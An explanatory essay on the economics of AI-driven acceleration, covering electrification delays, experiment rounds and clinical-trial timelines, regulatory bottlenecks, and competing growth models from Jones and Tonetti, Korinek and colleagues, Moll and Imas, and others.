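Firms may take decades to adopt a better method after someone invents it. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) describes this delay with electric motors. For about thirty years, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

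At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-story factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the others. Electricity thus reduced the need for buildings and equipment as well as fuel.

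David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100 a day to run, while a new electric one costs $70 a day to run and $40 a day to pay for. A firm that needs a new factory anyway chooses electricity, but a firm with a working steam factory keeps it, because switching would raise its daily cost to $110. If factories last 30 years, the change takes about 30 years. If the electric factory cost only $50 a day to run, the total would be $90 and every firm would want to rebuild at once.

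A large enough improvement can therefore greatly shorten the delay. That is one reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, and another is that many uses of AI need no new building. But technology alone did not end the delay in the 1920s. Grid power had become much cheaper, partly because political changes let utilities escape regulation by town governments. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to reorganize. Cleverer engineers could not have caused either change by themselves.

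### A ten-year project with eight years of waiting

In science, the scarce input is often time. Amdahl's law, the rule about the slowest parts of a computer program, also applies to a research project:

total time = thinking time + number of rounds of experiments × time per round.

Suppose a project takes ten years. Researchers spend two years thinking and eight years waiting for results from eight rounds of experiments, each lasting a year.

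| Change, added to those above | Thinking | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 8 rounds of 1 year | 10 years |
| Thinking becomes instant | 0 | 8 rounds of 1 year | 8 years |
| Half as many rounds | 0 | 4 rounds of 1 year | 4 years |
| Each round is four times as fast | 0 | 4 rounds of 3 months | 1 year |

Instant thinking makes the project only 1.25 times as fast. The other two changes are what finding a way around a fixed input means in practice, and they multiply that speed by eight. They also make fast thinking more valuable, because if the researchers still needed two years to think, the last project would take three years instead of one.

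Good design can sometimes greatly reduce the number of rounds. The biologist who looked for one gene in 1,000 by halving the candidates needed ten experiments, one after another. The biologist could instead give each gene a ten-digit binary number. The first experiment switches off all genes whose first digit is 1, the second all genes whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each result gives one digit of the right gene's number. Since no experiment depends on another, all ten can run at the same time, and the search takes one round instead of ten with no extra experiments.

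This works because the biologist knows all the candidates in advance. If the first result determines what to build for the second experiment, the second has to wait. Amodei thinks experiments will always take some minimum time and that researchers will always need some number of rounds to learn what they can't deduce. AI can reduce the number of rounds, but nobody knows by how much.

Shortening each round is harder, since much of the time is spent waiting for living things to grow. Asimov Press gives the example of cloning DNA, a routine step that takes up to a week, partly because biologists grow the DNA inside *E. coli* bacteria. These divide every 20 minutes at best, while a bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia divides every 9.4 minutes. Growing the DNA twice as fast, or without living cells, might save a day or two. Human cells divide only about once a day, and biologists studying how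 they behave can't use bacteria instead.

Some of the time researchers seem to spend waiting is actually spent troubleshooting. One London laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling its experiments. A more observant researcher might have found the problem in a week, and so might an AI system with sensors that could detect an oily film in a dish.

### A century of biology in a decade?

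Amodei's estimate of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years implies a speedup of 5 to 20 times. The project in the table, which became ten times as fast, shows that such a speedup is possible without assuming anything physically absurd, but that many things besides the thinking have to go right.

Part of Amodei's case is that important discoveries often came from small projects that few people thought promising. He infers that ingenuity mattered more than money. But he also says that a lack of support from other scientists delayed many of these discoveries for years, as happened with mRNA vaccines. Those delays are evidence of poor judgment by the people who hand out money and laboratory space, who could also hold back a brilliant AI scientist. If they were willing to follow its advice, AI might help more by advising them.

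The estimate depends on how many discoveries can proceed in parallel. At Amodei's rate of about one major discovery a year, a century of progress is about 100 discoveries. If all 100 are independent and each takes two years with AI's help, enough laboratories could make all of them in two years. If some discoveries build on others, the work takes at least ten years when the longest chain has five discoveries and at least 40 years when it has 20, however many laboratories there are.

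This explains why, in the essay, Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same rate. If each discovery in a chain takes a year and depends on the one before, ten fit into ten years but only one fits into a single year. Over the longer period, parallel work can multiply the number of chains.

New measurement tools are especially valuable because they can shorten many chains at once. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, according to Asimov Press, and every project that needed a genome benefited. But a new tool also adds a step, because someone has to build it first. Progress on tools can also stall. The price of making DNA fell about 200-fold in 25 years, to roughly 10 cents per letter, but has not fallen since 2020.

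I would therefore separate discoveries from treatments. A tenfold increase in the rate of discovery seems plausible if most chains are short, but Amodei also predicts the end of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan, which both depend on testing treatments in people.

### Do better drugs make trials faster?

Amodei thinks regulators could have approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in two months instead of nine. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that trials would take about a year because AI would design better drugs. If trials of a typical new drug took that long and only a few attempts were needed, they would fit easily within the time his forecast allows.

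In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its duration. About 10 percent of drugs that enter trials succeed. AI may well raise that figure, but researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait to see how the patients respond.

How long researchers wait for a trial's results depends on how often the event they are counting happens. Suppose a trial has 12,000 participants and must record 300 events. If the event is a broken bone and 1 percent of participants break one each year, this takes two and a half years. If it is a viral infection and 1 percent catch the virus each month, it takes two and a half months. The COVID-19 vaccine trials were like the second case, and governments were also eager to help. Their speed shows how fast a trial can be under the best conditions,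 but it is a poor guide to trials for arthritis or dementia.

Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Drug tests in rats predict human results unusually well, and 84 percent of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 percent for all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. Researchers have to wait for fractures to occur, so trials typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Cheap older drugs may also discourage companies, but the case shows that good candidates don't guarantee fast or plentiful trials.

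Success and speed are less separate than Teslo suggests. Researchers can use a smaller trial to show that a much more effective drug works, and Teslo notes that they can stop a trial early when a drug works overwhelmingly well. But however effective the drug is, a one-year trial can't show whether it is safe to take for ten years.

Drug development does not appear to have sped up recently. The time from the first human trial to the end of the process was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to figures from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a health-data company (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that the 2025 figure equals the longest of the past decade.

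Some of this time is spent on analysis, planning and paperwork between trials, which don't depend on biology. The IQVIA Institute reported in 2025 that the gaps between trials took up about 17 months, down from 32 months in 2022, and reported a year later that they had grown by three months. At about 20 months, they account for a sixth of the ten years. AI could help with the work that fills these gaps, but removing them entirely would still leave more than eight years.

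The institute also found higher success rates among programs that use AI, which fits Teslo's distinction. This evidence is early, though, and companies may be using AI on easier problems. As of July 2026, no AI-discovered drug had won approval in the United States, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026).

None of this refutes Amodei, because the data lag too far behind to reflect current AI. A drug that finished ten years of clinical development in 2025 entered human trials around 2015. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they credit current AI with work that began before it. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* objects to people who credited AI with a cancer vaccine whose first trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

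The length of trials matters most for learning. If half of candidates succeeded instead of a tenth, the same trials would produce five times as many drugs, but the first would arrive no sooner. If AI needs one year to design a drug and testing takes ten, none of its drugs will be ready within a decade. If testing takes three years, two generations of drugs fit in the decade, and AI can use results from the first to design the second. If testing takes one year, five generations fit. Teslo adds that AI needs data from people to design good drugs, so slow trials also hold back the AI.

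### When the limit is permission

Cowen told Amodei in 2024 that institutions would slow progress more than Amodei expected, and has since set out the case at length in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025). He argues that even if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) improves, progress will depend on how fast it approves them. He adds that much of the economy consists of governments, universities and other organizations that change slowly.

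Cowen also thinks that people will waste much of AI's extra intelligence when they work with it, because they can't tell how much better each new model is. New technologies also usually spread more slowly than experts expect. Electricity took up to forty years to spread, he says, though he expects AI to be faster. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. In *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he argues that stronger AI makes the weaknesses of the other inputs matter more. That is true in any model with σ below 1, as long as those weaknesses don't change.

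Patel described a farmer in 2000 BC who hears that growth will one day be ten or a hundred times faster and responds by listing bottlenecks. Patel asked Cowen what he would have said to this farmer. Cowen answered that he and the farmer would have agreed that faster growth would take a long time to arrive. It took nearly 4,000 years, so the example supports both Amodei's claim that bottlenecks can disappear and Cowen's claim that they can last.

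Amodei's reply on medicine is stronger. He accepts that regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, but notes that doctors and patients generally use approved drugs. Cowen's slow adopters therefore matter less in medicine than in, say, education. The FDA also doesn't approve a fixed number of drugs each year, so it could approve more of those it reviews if the candidates were better. Cowen's argument is stronger if the agency and the trials it requires can't handle many more applications.

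Unlike the time cells take to grow, institutional delays have no natural length. Regulators can drop a rule quickly or keep it for decades. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them, and the government only needs to be notified. Copying this system would require no new science. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that trial sites there can begin treating patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

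It's hard to say whether more intelligence would speed up such reforms. As AI adds to the promising drugs waiting for trials, each year of delay leads to more deaths and costs more money, which should increase the pressure for change. AI could also draft better rules and find compromises. But people who benefit from the old rules will have AI to help defend them too, and voters may reasonably want to move slowly with technology they don't trust.

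### Invention, time and consent

| Limit | What can loosen it |
|---|---|
| Scarce fuel, equipment or materials | Invention and investment, over years or decades |
| Many rounds of experiments | Better design and measurement |
| Slow cells and slow diseases | Time, or an early sign that predicts the outcome |
| Approval, data sharing and adoption | Consent |
| Physical laws | Nothing |

Many practical problems need more than one of these. In an osteoporosis trial, for example, researchers could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Such a substitute is called a surrogate endpoint. Someone has to discover it, check against the records of earlier patients that it predicts fractures, and persuade regulators to accept it. Teslo reports that this took 12 years for bone density. The obstacles were data scattered among companies and a long, opaque approval process, not the science.

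Scarcity did little to direct invention here because no company could keep the benefit to itself. When fuel became expensive, a firm that used less of it saved money, but a company that pays to establish a surrogate endpoint helps its competitors as much as itself, so each prefers to let another pay. AI could make the analysis much cheaper, but the companies would still have to share their data.

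Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment in it by 7 to 23 percent. Regulators usually accept surrogate endpoints for blood cancers but do so only about half the time for solid tumors, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money than solid tumors. If AI produces better drugs but trials stay slow, companies will probably concentrate on diseases where trials can produce results quickly.

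Aging is the extreme case. Amodei suggests that the most important missing tool in aging research may be a reliable biological marker, which would let researchers see within months whether a treatment slows aging. They could then test many treatments in a few years. But he admits that even if scientists doubled the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year timeframe, they might not know it yet. A marker can give good reason to expect that a 60-year-old will live to 150, but confirming it would take another 90 years.

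## How fast could the whole economy grow?

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and many people in the AI industry expect AI to raise that rate soon. Moll and Imas have collected some of their forecasts. Amodei says AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner expects it could reach 30 percent or more within a decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for an economy that doubles in the 2030s, perhaps repeatedly. Income doubles every 35 years at 2 percent growth and every five years at 15 percent.

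Most economists expect much less. Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent more reasonable for the next 10 to 15 years, and in one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Yet economists on both sides accept that growth could in theory explode. They disagree about how fast machines will take over tasks, how much the remaining human work will limit output, how quickly investors can build capital, and whether anyone will buy what it produces.

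### Why growth can explode in theory

In standard growth models, investment alone can't sustain growth, because each machine added to the same workforce raises output by less than the last, while the cost of replacing worn-out equipment keeps rising.

If machines could do all the work, doubling the machines would double output. Every input would then be accumulable, and capital would grow at the rate

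share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

Suppose each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year, the economy invests 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. These are roughly today's values, and they give annual growth of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent. So full automation doesn't cause explosive growth by itself, but it makes growth respond much more strongly to investment and to improvements in machines. If the economy invested half of its output, growth would be 15 percent. If it still invested 20 percent but machines improved by 3.6 percent a year, growth would reach about 15 percent after 20 years and keep rising.

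Automated research adds a second feedback. A richer economy can pay for more research, which improves machines and makes the economy richer again. If this feedback is strong enough, each doubling of the economy takes less time than the last, as with AI software, and in the equations income becomes infinite on a particular date. In reality, something the model leaves out, such as energy or land, would limit growth before then.

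In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model these feedbacks by ranking tasks from simple to complex and letting machines take over harder and harder ones. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, machines eventually do everything. If there are always enough harder tasks left, people never run out of work and wages may rise forever. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025) focus on the feedback from research.

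Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a model of how computing power produces better AI with a model of which tasks that AI automates. Its investors decide how much to spend and face extra costs if they expand very quickly. A model from the policy research organization RAND compares a world with autonomous AI agents to one where AI only assists people. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average between 2025 and 2045, assuming developers solve the safety problems.

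In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can replace labor broadly, but said high confidence in it was unwarranted.

### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti use history to estimate such a model's parameters. In their task model, which has a σ of 0.3, productivity can rise because machines get better at their tasks, because people get better at theirs, or for other reasons, such as higher product quality.

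In this model, the switch from people to machines adds nothing to productivity when it happens. Suppose a worker packs a box for $1, and the cost of packing it by machine falls gradually. The firm switches when the machine also costs $1, so at first it saves nothing. The savings come later, as the machine's cost falls to 90 cents and then to 50, while the worker's cost would have barely changed. Growth in TFP is therefore

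growth from people and other sources + capital's share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate).

For American private business from 1950 to 2023, this is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year. Almost all of it comes from machines improving faster than people.

The calculation relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks machines did in each decade. Jones and Tonetti limited the lists to tasks that were essential both in 1950 and now, and that people could in principle do. They gave every task equal weight. In recent years, machines did about 50 percent of tasks in retail and over 85 percent in computers and electronics.

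In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti call the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In March they still planned to repeat the exercise many times to measure its error.

They also assume that, on average, the tasks machines take over have above-average labor costs. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are easy for machines, and vice versa. If firms had mostly automated tasks with low labor costs instead, the estimated gap between machines and people would be smaller.

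The share of past growth due to automation can be nothing, half or nearly everything, depending on the question. Switching a task from labor to machines adds nothing to growth at the moment of the switch. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution at around half. If no new tasks had been automated since 1950, TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower according to the March draft, and essentially zero according to the January draft.

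The March figure falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. The figure also depends on the starting year. In software and retail, a freeze from 1987 would have eliminated at least half of TFP growth.

### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti project future growth by running, twice, a model in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research.

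In the first run, machines keep improving as they have in private business, and growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. According to the March draft, people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed constant. The January draft gave 19 percent, and slides Charles Jones presented on May 1 appear to give 15 percent.

Jones and Tonetti also compare two cases for the very long run. In one, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In the other, people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. Yet income follows almost the same path in both cases for the next 75 years. So if automation is slow, we could learn little from decades of growth data about whether an explosion is coming.

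In the other run, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March draft, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nearly reaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth is faster in the May slides, and it is 13 percent by 2040 in the version Bayesian Investor discusses, which uses a σ of 0.2.

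These dates need some adjustment because the fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4 percent, while Moll and Imas put actual growth at about 2 percent in September 2026. It makes more sense to count from when machines everywhere start to improve as computers have, with income becoming infinite about 40 years later. If that improvement started today, income would become infinite in the mid-2060s.

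Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number Φ (phi), which measures how strongly each advance feeds back into further advances. If Φ is below 1,

long-run growth in income per person = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ).

If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 for the slow run and 2.06 for the fast one. They also give a rough formula,

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ 3,

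where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It shows how much the long-run result depends on two uncertain numbers.

| Human tasks automated each year | σ | Φ | Long-run growth with population growth of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.1 | 0.80 | 4% |
| 1.7% | 0.3 | 0.98 | 41% |
| 1.7% | 0.5 | 1.30 | Explodes |
| 0.85% | 0.3 | 0.57 | 1.3% |
| 4% | 0.3 | 2.07 | Explodes |

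The second row shows how sensitive the result is. With their more exact Φ of 0.95, Jones and Tonetti get long-run growth of 19 percent instead of 41. If the population grew by only a third of a percent a year, long-run growth would be about 6 percent. And if the true pace of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, it would be lower than today's growth.

The prediction of slow growth over the next few decades is more robust than any of these long-run rates, because even a Φ of about 2 takes 40 years to produce an explosion. Jones argues that growth can accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) interprets this argument as support for modest effects over the medium term. But Jones also told the audience in May that AI will probably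 change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### What would the critics change?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey mainly objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, but Coey expects companies to aim their research at the tasks that most limit output. The model also can't represent AI that improves itself, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas.

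Firms have always had reason to work on their bottlenecks, though, so the historical rate of automation already reflects those efforts. Coey's point would matter if AI made such efforts much more successful.

Coey also thinks AI will probably change how research is done. It might raise φ, the effect of past ideas on new ones, by helping scientists build on earlier work, or raise λ by making better use of many researchers at once. Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2 and λ at 1. Their Φ is so close to 1 in the slow run that raising φ to −1.8 or λ to 1.06 would eventually make growth explode, but neither change would affect growth much in the next 20 years.

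Another of Coey's suggestions, which could matter sooner, is to let machines help people do a task better. In the current model, machines only replace them. If AI made nurses and electricians more productive at the tasks they keep, growth would rise even without more automation, and people would limit growth less. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, keeps the model but disputes the speed of automation. He expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because he thinks capable general-purpose robots will arrive around 2030. In his reading, the slow simulation has them arriving in the 2040s or later.

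Jones and Tonetti's formulas can show how fast automation would have to be for each forecast. If investment keeps up and nothing else improves, growth in income per person is roughly x/(1 − σ). With σ at 0.3, this gives:

| Growth a year | Roughly the forecast of | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time to automate half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | Past patterns | 1.7% | 41 years |
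| 4.5% | Moll and Imas | 3.2% | 22 years |
| 10% | Amodei, low end | 7% | 10 years |
| 15% | Amodei, high end | 10.5% | 7 years |
| 30% | McCluskey, for 2040 | 21% | 3 years |

With σ at 0.5, each rate of automation in the table could be almost 30 percent lower. That explains some of the gap between 2.4 and 30 percent growth, but far from all of it. McCluskey and Jones disagree mostly about x.

A 21 percent rate isn't absurd if one kind of robot can learn most jobs, because many tasks would then become automatable at about the same time. But companies would still have to build enough robots, and at first they would have far too few to do a fifth of the world's remaining work each year. McCluskey's forecast for 2040 allows about ten years to build them, which may be enough if robot factories multiply as quickly as Binder expects.

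### The case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas say that the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, but they doubt that it will lead to a similar explosion in GDP. They say double-digit growth would require fast automation, continued spending on what machines produce, willing buyers and investors, and no ruinous cyberattacks. They say it would also require AI to automate research so well that technology itself grows explosively.

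If each of these five conditions had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be about a third if they were independent. It would probably be higher than that because the conditions are linked, since AI that can do most jobs can probably also do much of research. The last condition may not be necessary. In Binder's calculation, a fully automated economy doubles about once a year without any new technology, although that requires robots that can do all physical work.

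The condition about spending is the hardest to avoid while people still do some of the work. As in Baumol's model, automated industries add to growth only in proportion to their share of spending, which may shrink as their products get cheaper. Moll and Imas are therefore making a claim about σ, as well as the speed of automation, when they point to messy jobs and services that customers want from a person.

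Moll and Imas also suggest that people forecast growth badly because they think in yearly rates. They recommend asking instead how much richer we will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich in that time would be a huge change, but it takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, we would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

This is a useful check on wild forecasts, but it also makes Moll and Imas's own baseline look less modest. Doubling income in 15 years takes average growth of 4.7 percent, and growth won't jump there from 2 percent overnight. If it rises steadily instead, it has to be above 7 percent by the end of the 15 years. Anyone who accepts their baseline level of income is therefore close to accepting double-digit growth by the early 2040s.

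They have bet money that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is a fair test of the most extreme forecasts but a weak test of their own forecast, because they would still win if growth reached 12 percent in 2033, far above their baseline.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute don't forecast growth. They turn assumptions about AI into GDP figures, and attach no probabilities to the results. Their three scenarios for 2030 are:

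| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks affected (product of the two) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

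In August 2026, the researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how well it will work. When the researchers put the answers into the model, the median growth rate was 5.3 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The typical respondent thought AI would be very capable but people would use it for only 40 percent of the tasks it could do.

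Amodei's 10 to 15 percent growth is close to the extreme scenario, but that scenario's 15.4 percent is for a single year. It comes from AI spreading quickly through cognitive occupations, which employ only 62 percent of workers. Once AI does nearly all of that work, this source of growth runs out. Keeping growth at 15 percent would take robots or much faster research. Korinek and colleagues leave out major advances in robotics, which is largely why their analysis stops at 2030.

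Research contributes surprisingly little in their model. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because physical tasks still limit research and new ideas take time to add up. They call this figure a likely lower bound.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the scenarios, suggests that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the model takes that improvement as given and doesn't explain it. More than one outside reviewer thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress, while some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

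The results also depend on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the return on capital rises by 1 percent, investors supply about 3 percent more of it. They chose a fairly high value because investors all over the world finance computing power, and companies can build it in a year or two. If investors supplied only 1 percent more, the extreme scenario would raise GDP by 21 percent instead of 32, and average wages would be 9 percent below their level without AI instead of 10 percent above it. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, GDP would rise by 43 percent and average wages by 30 percent.

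### Who buys the output?

Rapid growth takes a lot of investment, and whatever people invest they can't also consume. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that this could hold AI back in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper. Large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes to investment, so the consumer market shrinks relative to the economy and AI innovation may no longer be profitable.

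Suppose an economy produces 100 units, consumes 80 and invests 20. If output doubles to 200 and investment rises to 60 percent of the total, consumption is still 80. A company that developed better AI because it expected to sell twice as much to consumers would be disappointed.

Other firms would also buy AI to design machines and run factories. But those factories are worth building only if they eventually make something people want. An investment boom can last for years while investors expect future sales, as railway booms did, but it can end quickly when they stop expecting those sales.

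A government could support demand by moving income from the owners of AI to people who would spend more of it, but that would leave less to invest. In the fully automated economy described above, cutting investment from 50 to 30 percent of output would lower growth from 15 to 7 percent. So weak demand could prevent the fastest growth even if machines could do every task, though 7 percent would still be extraordinary by historical standards.

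### Why today's data fit every scenario

The latest growth figures provide little evidence yet about how fast the economy could grow. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI could do or help with about 14 percent of tasks, and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. If AI makes that work 35 to 57 percent more productive, and labor earns 60 percent of income, TFP is about 0.3 percent higher than it would be without AI. Spread over two years, this adds less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, and productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons.

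Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation predicts growth of about 2 percent in 2026, which is also consistent with all three of Anthropic's scenarios. GDP differs by no more than a few tenths of a percent between the scenarios until mid-2026, and almost all the difference appears after 2027. By 2030, TFP grows by 1.2 percent a year in the modest scenario, 2.3 percent in the substantial one and 7.3 percent in the extreme one, compared with 1 percent without AI. Several years of TFP growth above 2 percent would be hard to reconcile with the slow simulation or the modest scenario, though economists would first have to rule out an ordinary boom.

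GDP could also miss part of what AI does. If someone uses a free chatbot to write a contract instead of paying a lawyer $500, measured spending falls by $500 even though the person gets the contract and keeps the money. Korinek and colleagues leave such household uses out of their model, and Moll and Imas expect GDP to understate the benefits of AI for similar reasons. Data on how many tasks AI does and how much time it saves could therefore show a change before GDP does.
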